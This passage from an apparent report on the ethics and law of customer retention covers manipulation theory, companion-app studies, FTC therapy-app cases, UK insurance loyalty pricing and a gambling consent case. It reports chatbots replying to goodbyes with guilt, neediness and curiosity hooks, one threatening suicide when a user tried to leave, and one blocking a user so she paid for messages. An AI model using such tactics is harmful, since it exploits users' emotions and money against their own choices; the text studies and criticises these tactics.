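A chatbot can make leaving harder without adding a screen or hiding a button. Its reply to a customer who wants to cancel can be entirely true and still make her feel guilty, worried or curious enough to stay. Many people would call that manipulation, but philosophers disagree about the definition, so the same reply can count as manipulation under one definition and not under another. The disagreement matters most in therapy and companionship apps, where customers may tell a chatbot about their fears and debts while the company profits if they stay.

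### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Suppose a therapy app charges £60 a month for weekly sessions with a human therapist and access to a chatbot at any time. A customer whose employer has cut her hours asks the chatbot to cancel.

The company could try to persuade the customer by giving her reasons she can weigh, such as having the chatbot remind her of two sessions she has already paid for. It could deceive her by causing her to believe something false, for example that her therapist had advised her to continue. It could coerce her by leaving her no acceptable alternative, for example by withholding a prescription she depends on until she agrees to keep paying.

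Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's deliberation instead of informing it. A lie can do that, so manipulation overlaps with deception, but the encyclopedia's examples also include guilt trips, nagging and playing on someone's fears, which don't require false statements.

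Now suppose the chatbot replies, "You've made such progress, are you sure you want to leave now?" The customer's anxiety has eased since she joined, so the reply isn't a lie. She can still cancel, so it isn't coercion either.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It defines an influence as covert if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

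As with the cash-advance app's personalised buttons, the customer can read the chatbot's sentence but can't see why she got it. If the system learned that praise works best on people whose last payment failed, it is using a weakness she doesn't know it has found. On this account, the same sentence could be manipulative if a model picked it for her but not if the app sends it to everyone.

The main objection to the account is that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative. A defender can reply that someone who knows she is being guilt-tripped can allow for it when she decides. If she gives in anyway, she has acted on a bad reason, but the decision was hers. This reply is awkward for retention because it implies that a chatbot that openly begged customers to stay would not be manipulating them, however bad it made them feel.

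The philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation as an attempt to give someone false beliefs, give her emotions that don't fit her situation, or draw her attention away from what matters most to the decision. On this account, whether the sentence is manipulative depends on how the customer's treatment is going. If she is halfway through and likely to relapse, some worry about stopping is appropriate, and the sentence is close to a fair warning. If she has achieved what she came for, her progress is a good reason to stop, and the sentence makes it feel like a reason to keep paying. It may also draw her attention away from the £60, which she needs for rent.

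Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether a state of mind counts as faulty based on what the influencer believes or on the facts. The first version is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no view about whether this customer ought to worry. Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, avoids this problem by treating manipulation as a kind of negligence. On his account, a manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person a good reason to act. A company that chose the sentence only because it reduced cancellations would fit that description, even if the sentence was good advice for this customer.

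Nagging was a problem for Noggle's original account because someone can give in to it without holding a false belief or feeling an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 he proposed that this kind of pressure works by getting people to make the mistake of acting against their better judgement. A customer makes this mistake if she still thinks she should cancel but stays to end an awkward conversation.

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls a statement manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He objects to manipulation because it fails to respect people's autonomy and because it may lead them to make choices that serve the manipulator's welfare at the expense of their own. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he says that AI and algorithms make it easier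 to manipulate people into giving up their time and money.

"Are you sure?" gives the customer almost nothing to reflect on, though prompting her to reflect counts in the company's favour. It doesn't mention the price, what will happen to her treatment or where else she could get help. In a better message, the company would tell her that cancelling saves her £60 a month and ends her sessions on Friday, and that she can refer herself to free NHS talking therapy. If her therapist thinks stopping now is risky, the company could add that, with the reason.

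The word "sufficiently" is open to interpretation, and Sunstein himself doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation. He thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against the worst cases. The ethicist Anne Barnhill similarly suggests identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether that feature is a problem. For the chatbot's sentence, this means checking whether the system chose it because of signs of distress, whether anyone knew if the customer still needed treatment, and whether she could see what staying would cost. The company can answer all of these questions from its own records without settling the philosophical dispute.

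### How companion apps reply to goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots that play friends, partners or confidants. Users often say goodbye to the chatbot, which gives it a chance to reply before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps responded to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. These goodbyes were simulated, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells".

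Two of the researchers read 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The share was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.ai, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The conversations were only four exchanges long, so the tactics didn't depend on a long relationship with the user. Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can respond to a goodbye without manipulation, though a single app can't establish why it behaved differently.

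De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to the researchers' own chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye as instructed and got one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (out of 100) |
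| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says the chatbot needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, appeared in 3% of the manipulative replies, and the experiments did not test it. The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic.

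All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people sent an average of 3.6 more messages, compared with 0.2 after the neutral goodbye. Curiosity explained part of this effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this reply worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. It might therefore also work for an ordinary customer service chatbot, although nobody in these experiments was talking to one.

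Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed under any of the tactics. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words but not the extra time, probably because angry people sent a quick complaint and left. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. About 75% of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. Much of the additional engagement was therefore people repeating their goodbyes, which a company would be wrong to count as interest.

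The reply suggesting that the user is leaving too soon is most like the therapy app's sentence. It added 27 seconds, and only 6% of the people who wrote back after it reacted negatively. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not significantly raise their intention to leave the app. The begging and restraining replies raised that intention sharply. A company that tested all five replies and dropped the ones that put customers off would therefore keep this one and the hint. Luguri and Strahilevitz similarly found that the milder dark patterns they tested caused little anger.

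These experiments don't show that such replies stop anyone from cancelling a subscription. A person loses nothing by ending a conversation and can come back the next day. The participants had no subscription to cancel, and in the first experiment they were told when to say goodbye. People's stated intentions to leave an imaginary app may also differ from what paying customers do. Still, 27 seconds is long enough to read a save offer, so even a brief delay could matter if the company uses it to make one.

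Shen and colleagues quote a 2025 Character.AI screen shown to people deleting their accounts, a step close to cancellation. It warned them that they would lose their characters, chats and "the love that we shared". The warning about chats is useful because users may want to save them first. The line about love adds no information about what deletion does, and it implies that the user had a loving relationship with the app. Nobody has published how many people changed their minds after reading the message.

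### Accounts from users and a list of possible patterns

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults with current or past romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of the participants also shared chat extracts. Six of the relationships had ended. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another participant wanted to leave the app Kindroid but went back, partly because its characters seemed so lifelike.

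In the most serious case, a woman tried to end her relationship with a Character.AI companion, which another user had based on a character from a book, and the chatbot threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her and put her off trying another AI relationship. The company could not easily have listed this reply in advance, since a language model generated it while playing a role that a user had written, but that does not excuse the company for letting it through.

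Another participant said that when she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her. Winning him back used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay to continue. Her account doesn't establish that the company designed the arguments to sell messages, but the company would earn the money either way, and a system trained on purchases could learn to start more arguments.

The same study includes people who valued what they were paying for. One participant thought $40 was worth it because talking to his companion about autism and family problems helped his mental health. The study had only 16 participants, and the researchers found some of them through public posts about their relationships, so it can show that these things happen but not how often.

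*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, covers a much wider range of designs. It lists 37 dark patterns, selected from earlier research, that could apply to chatbots. These include ways of collecting data, misleading users, prolonging conversations, creating false emotional connections and pushing people to spend money. Barriers to deleting an account, simulated vulnerability and pressured selling are among them.

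The 37 patterns are possible designs, and Joshi and colleagues call the effects they discuss hypothetical. They illustrate some patterns with documented cases from real products and others with replies they got by prompting chatbots themselves, which might not recur in another session. Of the patterns relevant to leaving, researchers have observed guilt-inducing goodbyes in several apps and measured their effect on short conversations. There is much weaker evidence that a chatbot's emotional hold on someone makes her keep paying, and it comes mainly from individual accounts such as the one about arguments and free messages.

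Joshi and colleagues also point out that a chatbot can produce a dark pattern that nobody designed, because its replies depend on its training as well as its interface. The experiments on models trained for user approval showed how this can happen. But differences between products, such as the gap between PolyBuzz and Flourish, suggest that design choices still matter.

### BetterHelp and Cerebral

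The FTC has taken action against paid therapy services over their use of data and their cancellation processes. The two best-known cases show how a mental-health company can use its position against its customers, though neither concerned a manipulative chatbot.

BetterHelp sells online counselling with human therapists. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company had promised to keep people's health information private, then shared it with Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. The information included email addresses and answers to a health questionnaire. BetterHelp used it to advertise to people who had visited its website and to find others like its existing customers. The company agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's order bans it from sharing health data for advertising and restricts how it can use personal information to advertise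 to people who have already visited its site or used its app.

That second restriction directly affects retention. A message urging a former customer to return to therapy may be welcome, but on a shared computer it may reveal that she was in therapy. A customer who told a counselling service about her debts did so to get help. If the company used that information to work out which offer she would find hardest to refuse, its message could be manipulative on Susser and colleagues' account, even if it contained no emotional language.

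In 2024, the FTC alleged that Cerebral, which sells online mental-health treatment and medication, had passed information on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. It also alleged that Cerebral promised customers they could cancel at any time, then put them through a multi-step process that often took days. The company agreed to pay more than $7 million, including $5.1 million for refunds to customers affected by the cancellation practices. The settlement also required it to make cancelling easy and barred it from using health information for most advertising.

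A cancellation process that takes several days may be harder for someone with depression to complete, because low energy and poor concentration are common symptoms. If she is also short of money, she may be unable to pay for a better service until the old one stops charging her. By keeping such a patient subscribed, Cerebral's process could therefore also have kept her from getting treatment.

### State laws on therapy and companion chatbots

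Several American states have passed laws on these services since 2025. Some regulate who may provide therapy, and others regulate what a chatbot must disclose.

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but not to make treatment decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Nevada had already barred companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental-health care. These laws address bad treatment and false claims about expertise, so a licensed therapist's app could comply with both and still send a guilt-inducing message from its billing department.

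Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots is more relevant to retention. It restricts the sale and sharing of what users tell the chatbot, requires companies to label advertisements in a conversation, and limits how they can use a person's messages to target advertising. But it lets companies use those messages to decide whether to show an advertisement if the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. A company could argue that a save offer is such an advertisement, which would exempt the targeting most relevant to a distressed customer from that rule.

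New York and California regulate companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide-prevention procedure, and adds reminders for children to take breaks. An early draft of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that provision.

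A reminder that the chatbot is not human does little to counter manipulative goodbyes. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and many still answered politely. None of these five laws specifically prohibits a chatbot from making an adult feel guilty about leaving.

### When leaving is a success

A music service can reasonably treat more listening as a rough sign that customers like it. Time spent is a much worse sign that therapy is helping, because someone who recovers should need less of it. A customer who opens a therapy app every night may be practising useful exercises, or she may be seeking reassurance that eases her anxiety for an hour without addressing its cause.

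Joshi and colleagues cite research in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and other research in which heavy use increased it and cut people off from their friends. Shen and colleagues report that depression and anxiety are associated with dependence on chatbots. This could be because heavy use makes people worse, because people who feel worse use chatbots more, or both. A count of minutes or active days can't separate these explanations. Critics doubt there is enough evidence of lasting harm to call heavy chatbot use an addiction, so a company should not treat every frequent user as ill.

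Treating every departure as a recovery would be just as wrong, because people also leave when treatment isn't working or when they can no longer pay for treatment that is. Someone in the last group can relapse after stopping, and if she then misses work or loses her job, that can cost her far more than the subscription. Cancelling her subscription without comment may respect her request but still leave her worse off.

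As with the cash-advance app, a retention report can't show whether the customers a message kept had recovered or still needed treatment. If the "such progress" message kept 60 people paying the therapy app for another month, the company would report £3,600 in revenue in either case.

The company could learn more by asking people why they are leaving, but they should be able to cancel without answering. Someone who has recovered needs only a confirmation and perhaps a note on how to return. Someone who has seen no benefit may need a different kind of treatment, which the app might not offer. If someone can't pay, the company could lower the fee, finish the course without charge or help her move to a free service. If it can do none of these, it should at least tell her how to find help elsewhere and let her take her records.

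A therapist's advice deserves more weight than a retention message because the therapist knows the patient and has professional duties to her, but it deserves less weight if the company pays therapists by how many customers they keep. The same problem arises if a chatbot gives clinical advice in one message and, in the next, makes an offer meant to stop her from cancelling, since the customer can't tell whether "I think you should continue" reflects her symptoms or the company's sales target.

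### The missing evidence on financial distress

No study discussed in this section compares financially distressed users of therapy or companion apps with other users. De Freitas and colleagues paid their participants, who could stay in the chat for free. Chen and Hiniker report their participants' age, gender and ethnicity but not their income. The FTC's cases against BetterHelp and Cerebral do not establish how many affected customers were behind on their bills.

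The indirect evidence doesn't show whether financially distressed customers would be more or less likely to stay after an emotional appeal. Shen and colleagues cite research that links low socioeconomic status to a higher risk of behavioural addictions in general. People who can't afford a human therapist may also rely more on a cheap chatbot, which would make its emotional appeals harder to resist. But some customers will have to leave whatever the chatbot replies, as with the cash-advance app.

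To find out, researchers would need to follow people who ask to cancel and record whether they can afford the fee, how their symptoms change and whether they find treatment elsewhere. Without exposing anyone to a manipulative message, they could grant every cancellation immediately, give a randomly chosen group details of free or cheaper treatment, and compare both groups' health and finances three months later.

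## Exploitation when the customer agrees

A company can keep a customer without deceiving her, obstructing her or playing on her feelings. Even if it states its price accurately, she agrees to pay it and she is better off with the service than without it, she might still complain of exploitation. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it does not require deception. Insurance is a good test case because for years British insurers charged many customers more when they expected them to stay.

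### The no-worse-off argument

Suppose a woman has insured her house with the same company for six years. Her renewal notice quotes £238, while a new customer with the same risk would pay £130. The insurer could defend the price like this:

1. The notice stated the price accurately.
2. She was free to refuse, and she renewed.
3. She is better off insured at £238 than uninsured, since a fire could cost her the house.
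4. The insurer had no duty to insure her at all.
5. Offering her a deal that benefits her cannot be worse than offering her nothing, so the insurer did nothing wrong.

In his 1996 book *Exploitation*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides gain and consent, as long as one side takes an unfair share of the gain. A driver stuck in a snowdrift may gladly pay £500 for a tow that normally costs £80, and the tow-truck owner has still exploited him. But if the owner is free to drive past, it is hard to see how helping at a high price could be worse. Philosophers call the claim that it cannot be worse the nonworseness claim. Wertheimer found it difficult to refute, and he did not think that the state should ban every exploitative deal.

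The insurer's third premise depends on a comparison that favours the insurer. The woman is better off than she would be without insurance, but £108 worse off than if she had bought a new customer's policy elsewhere. The insurer can reply that she should have switched. That reply is fair if she knew that loyal customers paid more and could not be bothered to look, but much weaker if she assumed that her renewal price was competitive.

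The argument works better for someone who has no alternative. Suppose an overdrawn customer of the cash-advance app would pay £12 a month in bank charges without it, and every other app has turned her down. The app predicts that she will stay and raises her monthly fee from £8 to £11. She still saves £1 a month, which she would lose if the app closed her account.

### Fair prices and duties to people with few alternatives

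One reply is that a price can be unfair even when the customer is better off paying it than having no deal. Wertheimer suggested comparing it with the price in a competitive market where neither side takes advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. If well-informed customers with several apps to choose from would pay £8, the company is taking an extra £3 from this customer only because she has nowhere else to go.

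The competitive price can be hard to determine. In the insurance example it is probably not £130, because insurers sold first-year policies cheaply, expecting to charge more later. A competitive price also doesn't help customers who cannot afford it. An £8 fee might be competitive and still leave a customer without money for food.

Other philosophers start from what people owe to those who depend on them. Robert Goodin argues that we have a special responsibility to protect people who are vulnerable to our actions, and that we exploit them if we take advantage of them when we should show restraint. Ruth Sample argues that profiting from someone while disregarding her basic needs fails to respect her. On either view, a company that knows a customer cannot cover her rent may owe her better terms than the market offers, such as a waived fee.

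One objection is that such duties make poor customers expensive to serve, so companies may avoid those customers. It also seems odd to blame a company that helps a poor customer a little but not the many companies that do nothing for her. Matt Zwolinski makes a similar point in defending sellers who raise prices after a disaster.

But a person can have a duty that applies only if she chooses to get involved. Someone may be allowed to stay out of a burning building, but if she goes in and could carry out two children as easily as one, she should not leave one behind. Similarly, an insurer could have no duty to accept a customer and still have a duty to charge her fairly once it accepts her, at least if it can afford to.

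A company trying to retain a customer already has a relationship with her. She may have stopped collecting quotes because she trusted her insurer, which then uses its records of that relationship to work out how much more she will pay.

The nonworseness claim is also weaker as an argument against regulation. When a regulator limits prices, companies may keep selling at the lower price, so the regulator is not choosing between an unfair deal and no deal. It can check whether companies do keep selling.

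### How insurers priced loyalty

The FCA's final report on home and motor insurance, *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), describes "price walking", in which an insurer raises a customer's price a little at each renewal. When setting prices, most insurers considered how likely the customer was to switch, now or in the future.

A simplified example shows why this is profitable. Suppose a policy costs an insurer £270 to provide, and it can charge £300 or £340 at renewal. Among customers who rarely compare prices, 90% renew at the lower price and 85% at the higher one. The higher price raises the average profit per customer from £27 (90% of £30) to £59.50 (85% of £70). Among keen shoppers, 70% renew at £300 but only 25% at £340, so the higher price cuts the average profit from £21 to £17.50. The insurer earns the most by charging the first group £340 and the second £300. It uses the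 same prediction as a churn model, but charges more to customers who are unlikely to leave.

The FCA compared average prices for a typical risk:

| Policy | New customer | With the insurer for over five years | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor | £285 | £370 | 30% |
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |
| Contents | £56 | £138 | 146% |

In 2018, 6 million policyholders paid high prices. They would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average for their risk. Some insurers also made it difficult to stop a policy from renewing automatically, for example by requiring a phone call.

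The economics consultancy Oxera's *GI pricing practices market study* notes that the FCA's interim findings contained no evidence that insurers were making excessive profits. Much of the extra money was spent on attracting new customers, through discounts and through marketing and other costs that the FCA put at £2 billion a year for insurers alone. Loyal customers were therefore partly subsidising people who switched.

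### What the ban changed

Since 1 January 2022, the FCA has required insurers to offer renewing home and motor customers a price no higher than they would offer them as new customers. It also required insurers to make automatic renewal easy to stop. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) assessed the results for the FCA in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, using data from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers.

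| Average price paid | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home, new customers | £177 | £222 |
| Home, existing customers | £272 | £272 |
| Motor, new customers | £458 | £569 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437 | £460 |

In home insurance, the price gap between new and existing customers fell from about £95 to £49, almost entirely because prices rose for new customers. But existing customers' prices stayed flat during a period of high inflation, so they fell in real terms.

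After the ban, the gap between what new and existing customers pay for motor insurance grew, which Chan and colleagues count as a success. Existing customers tend to be safer drivers, so they should pay less. Before the ban, the two groups paid similar amounts because insurers kept the savings from safer driving as profit.

Prices were also rising for many other reasons, such as the cost of spare parts. To isolate the ban's effect, Chan and colleagues compared groups of policies where insurers had raised prices steeply the longer customers stayed with groups where they had not. They estimate that the ban cut the average motor premium by £6.63, though the true figure could be from £0.68 to £12.59. A £6.63 cut would save drivers about £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the FCA had predicted. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

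New customers lost the cheapest deals. Chan and colleagues could not tell how well off these customers were, because their data covered policies, not policyholders' finances. The losers may have been comfortable households that enjoyed hunting for bargains, or poor ones that had to switch every year. The winners may have been people who struggled to compare policies, or wealthy people who did not bother.

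Insurers may also have found ways around the ban. An insurer can launch a brand with low prices, raise them for everyone once the brand has enough customers, and then repeat this with another. It can also launch a basic version of a policy at a low price and leave existing customers on the more expensive one. The number of "essentials" car policies, which offer less cover, almost tripled after the ban. Chan and colleagues found no general reduction in the features of the policies they studied, though a quarter of the insurers in their sample did not sell essentials policies. The consumer group Fairer Finance thinks it strange that the FCA has distanced itself from the idea that its ban sped up the reduction in cover.

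For someone short of money, reduced cover can cancel out the benefit of a lower price. The compulsory excess, the part of a claim the customer must pay, also rose in motor insurance after the ban, although Chan and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the ban. A driver with no savings may be unable to pay the excess and so get little use from a policy she has kept up for years.

Still, insurers kept selling after the ban, and wrote about 43 million home and motor policies in 2024. In this market at least, they could offer insurance without price walking.

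### Allstate's plan in Maryland

American insurers have also considered pricing of this kind. In February 2020, Consumer Reports and The Markup, a technology news organisation, published an analysis of a plan that the insurer Allstate had submitted to regulators in Maryland. Allstate had recalculated what its drivers should pay for their risk and found that many of its prices were out of date. It proposed using an algorithm to decide how far to move each customer's price towards the new one, based partly on how likely the customer was to leave.

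The reporters examined figures for about 93,000 customers. Some of those already paying the most would have faced increases of up to 20%, while the limit for other customers was 5%. Customers who were overpaying would have received a cut of at most 0.5%, even if they were owed hundreds of dollars. The plan never took effect in Maryland because the state's regulator rejected it as discriminatory.

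The analysis shows how a company can calculate a price based on risk and then adjust it according to what customers will tolerate. It does not show that Allstate would have charged distressed customers the most, because a high premium may reflect several cars or a history of accidents rather than poverty.

### Whether willingness to stay can justify a price

Charging people different prices for the same thing is common and often harmless. A cinema offers cheap tickets to students because they would otherwise stay at home, and a new gym may offer a discount to its first members. An insurer could argue that it does the same when it gives a discount to people who would otherwise go elsewhere.

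Unlike price walking, the student discount follows a rule that everyone can see, and it tends to favour people with less money. Price walking was hard to see, and many customers did not know about it. The FCA found that people who paid high premiums were less likely to understand insurance or know how renewing affected their price. An insurer that predicted these customers would stay was partly predicting that they did not know they should leave.

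According to the interim version of the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices*, both people who stayed and people who shopped around thought price walking was wrong, even though those who shopped around benefited from it. One interviewee said that "it makes me feel cheated".

A better case for charging loyal customers more would be that some of them cost more to serve, for instance because they phone instead of using a website. But plenty of loyal customers never call, so the insurer should charge for the phone calls instead.

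The ban does not rule out all pricing by willingness to pay. Insurers can still take a larger profit from some types of customer than from others, provided that a renewing customer pays no more than she would as a new one. A company could therefore comply while charging more from the first day to customers who seem unlikely to compare prices. Competition limits this to some extent, because a new customer has usually just seen other quotes.

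### Whether distressed customers are the ones who stay

The FCA's *Premium hikes driven by claims costs* describes the loyal customers who paid more as "often vulnerable", but the evidence is less clear. Oxera reports that a third of the people who paid high prices showed at least one characteristic of vulnerability. That would suggest that insurers' pricing hit vulnerable people hardest only if a smaller share of other customers were vulnerable. Some of that third may have been vulnerable for reasons other than money, such as bereavement.

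Financial distress could make customers more or less likely to stay. Someone short of money may compare insurance prices more carefully, which fits the research suggesting that people under scarcity remember prices better. Yet in the payment-card study, people who had borrowed cash on their cards were more likely to let subscriptions continue. A customer may also stay because she fears that a new insurer will check her credit record or demand a year's premium in advance.

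A distressed customer can get a good price for the policy and still pay more through extras. Oxera notes that insurers and intermediaries earned their profits mainly from extras such as add-ons and premium finance, the credit that lets people pay monthly. A household that cannot pay £500 at once has to borrow it, so it pays interest even if it compares quotes carefully.

To settle the matter for its own customers, a company would have to check whether those in arrears pay more than others with the same risk. If they do, showing that its model never used income would not refute the complaint that they pay more because they have few options. If they pay less because they switch every year, a rule against loyalty pricing could raise their bills.

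### The gambler who ticked every box

The second premise of the insurer's defence was that the customer agreed. In a recent case about gambling advertisements and personal data, British courts had to decide how much a person's agreement should count when their judgement is impaired.

The claimant, anonymised as RTM, described himself as a recovering gambling addict. He sued the company behind Sky Betting and Gaming, arguing that from 2017 to early 2019 it had profiled him and sent him personalised marketing without valid consent, and that this made him gamble and lose more. SBC News' *Sky Betting and Gaming data consent case to return to High Court* (2026) puts his losses at £45,000. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports that the emails at issue averaged two a day.

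The company had records of his consent. When he activated his account in April 2017, he clicked "accept and close" on a notice about cookies. The records also showed that he opted in to direct marketing on 26 July, though he could not remember doing so. The marketing messages began two days later.

In 2018 the company asked its customers to consent again because new data protection rules were about to take effect. They had to scroll through the terms and tick two boxes, then do the same for a privacy notice. According to the records, RTM ticked all four boxes and chose to keep his marketing preferences. He said that he had not read the privacy notice and would have ticked the boxes only to make the notice go away.

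Data protection law defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes, and the company has to prove it. In January 2025, the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, ruled for RTM using a test with three parts:

- Subjective consent: what the person actually understood and wanted.
- Autonomy: if he did not understand, whether he had freely chosen to agree without informing himself.
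- Evidence: whether the company could prove that he had consented in one of these ways.

She thought most customers who went through the 2018 process probably chose freely. But the company had to prove that RTM himself had consented, and she accepted that gambling had compromised his decisions. He had clicked the buttons without thinking about it, and his response to the marketing was closely connected to his compulsion to gamble. She said the decision was possibly "a fine balance" and limited it to his circumstances and that period.

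### Why the Court of Appeal disagreed

In April 2026, the Court of Appeal unanimously overturned the ruling. Lord Justice Warby held in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the person signified agreement, such as by ticking a box, and that this act was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A court judges this from the communications between the two sides and the general nature of their relationship. It does not ask what the person was thinking or whether a personal vulnerability impaired their choice.

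Warby began with the wording of the law, which defines consent as an "indication" and so as something a person does. Earlier European cases supported this reading. In one, a lottery website had relied on a pre-ticked box for consent to cookies, and the court ruled that leaving the box ticked was not consent. The court also required the website to give people enough information to understand the cookies, but did not ask whether a particular visitor had understood.

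Warby also worried that, under the High Court's test, even the best consent process would fail whenever a customer had an addiction that the company could not detect. The same problem could arise outside gambling, for example if a customer ticked a box because a blackmailer had told him to. He doubted that lawmakers had intended a system in which no company could be sure it was complying, especially as one of their stated aims was legal certainty.

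He also thought the High Court's test was vague. The law generally holds adults with mental capacity to their decisions, including unwise ones. The judge had instead measured the "quality" of RTM's consent and found it too low, without explaining the scale or the threshold. She had also decided the case on a basis that RTM had not argued and that the company had no fair chance to answer.

The company and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had accepted as a compromise that a gambling problem could matter if the company knew or should have known about it. The court rejected even this, because it would mean investigating the minds of both the customer and the company, and could require the company to prove that it had not known about a problem. The court held that the company's knowledge was irrelevant to consent. SBC News was therefore wrong to report that the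 ruling essentially decided that the company could not have known about RTM's gambling problem.

These reasons are persuasive when a company cannot know about a customer's problem, but less persuasive when its software already looks for signs of it. A retention system that reacts to failed payments is using evidence of distress, so a court could determine what the company knew without much guesswork. The court answered that such cases might belong under other parts of the law.

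### The arguments left open

Warby suggested two such arguments, without deciding whether either would succeed. The first is that a customer's agreement might not count as "unambiguous" if he has told the company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely. The second is about fairness, which data protection law requires in addition to a legal basis such as consent. Using someone's data might be unfair if the company "knew or should have known" that something had overborne his will or compromised his ability to choose. A court could also consider whether a gambling company had broken its industry's code for protecting vulnerable people.

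Companies can sometimes use personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest in doing so. At the trial, Sky Betting's own lawyers had conceded that a gambling company could not rely on this to market to a problem gambler if it had grounds to know about the problem. The High Court had not found that Sky Betting had such grounds.

The law firm Lewis Silkin advises companies that have signs a customer is vulnerable to consider whether continuing to market to that person is fair, even if the customer has validly consented, and to record what they decide. The words "should have known" could matter here because they would stop a company from protecting itself by ignoring its own data, which it might be able to do under the EU's proposed rule on personalised prices.

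SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* (2026) similarly distinguishes capacity from vulnerability. A person who lacks the mental capacity to decide may be unable to consent, but someone who has it can consent however desperate they are. Almost everyone in financial distress has capacity, so their consent to marketing will usually be valid if the company asked for it properly.

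The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM still had claims that the company had used his data unfairly. He also appealed to the Supreme Court, which allowed part of his appeal to proceed on 28 September 2026 (UK Supreme Court, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). The issues he raised include whether consent has a subjective element, but the court's case summary does not specify which issues it will hear.

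### What agreement does not settle

Suppose a customer of the cash-advance app ticks a clearly worded box agreeing to personalised offers based on her account. Two months later a payment fails, and the app uses that fact to offer her half price for three months if she stays. Under the Court of Appeal's test, her consent to this use of her data is probably valid. She then accepts the discount, so she has agreed to both the use of her data and the offer itself.

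Neither ticking the box nor accepting the discount establishes that the company treated the customer fairly. When she ticked the box, she could not know that the app would time its offer to a failed payment. Her acceptance of the discount shows that she preferred it to the other options on the screen that day. If the app could have offered, at little cost, to cancel her subscription and waive what she owed, but did not, her choice does not show whether she would have preferred that.

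The ban on loyalty pricing works differently, because a customer cannot waive it. An insurer may not charge her £238 when it would charge her £130 as a new customer, even if she has read the notice and is happy to pay. The FCA does not have to find out what she understood, whether she was short of money or what the insurer knew about her. But the rule only caps her price at what a new customer would pay, so it does not help her if she cannot afford £130 either.

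## How UK, US and EU law test a retention practice

The Court of Appeal tested the gambler's consent by looking at how the company had asked for it, while the ban on loyalty pricing depends only on what the customer pays. Other laws that apply to retention are similarly divided between those that test a company's technique, meaning how it influenced the customer, and those that test the outcome, meaning what she gained or lost.

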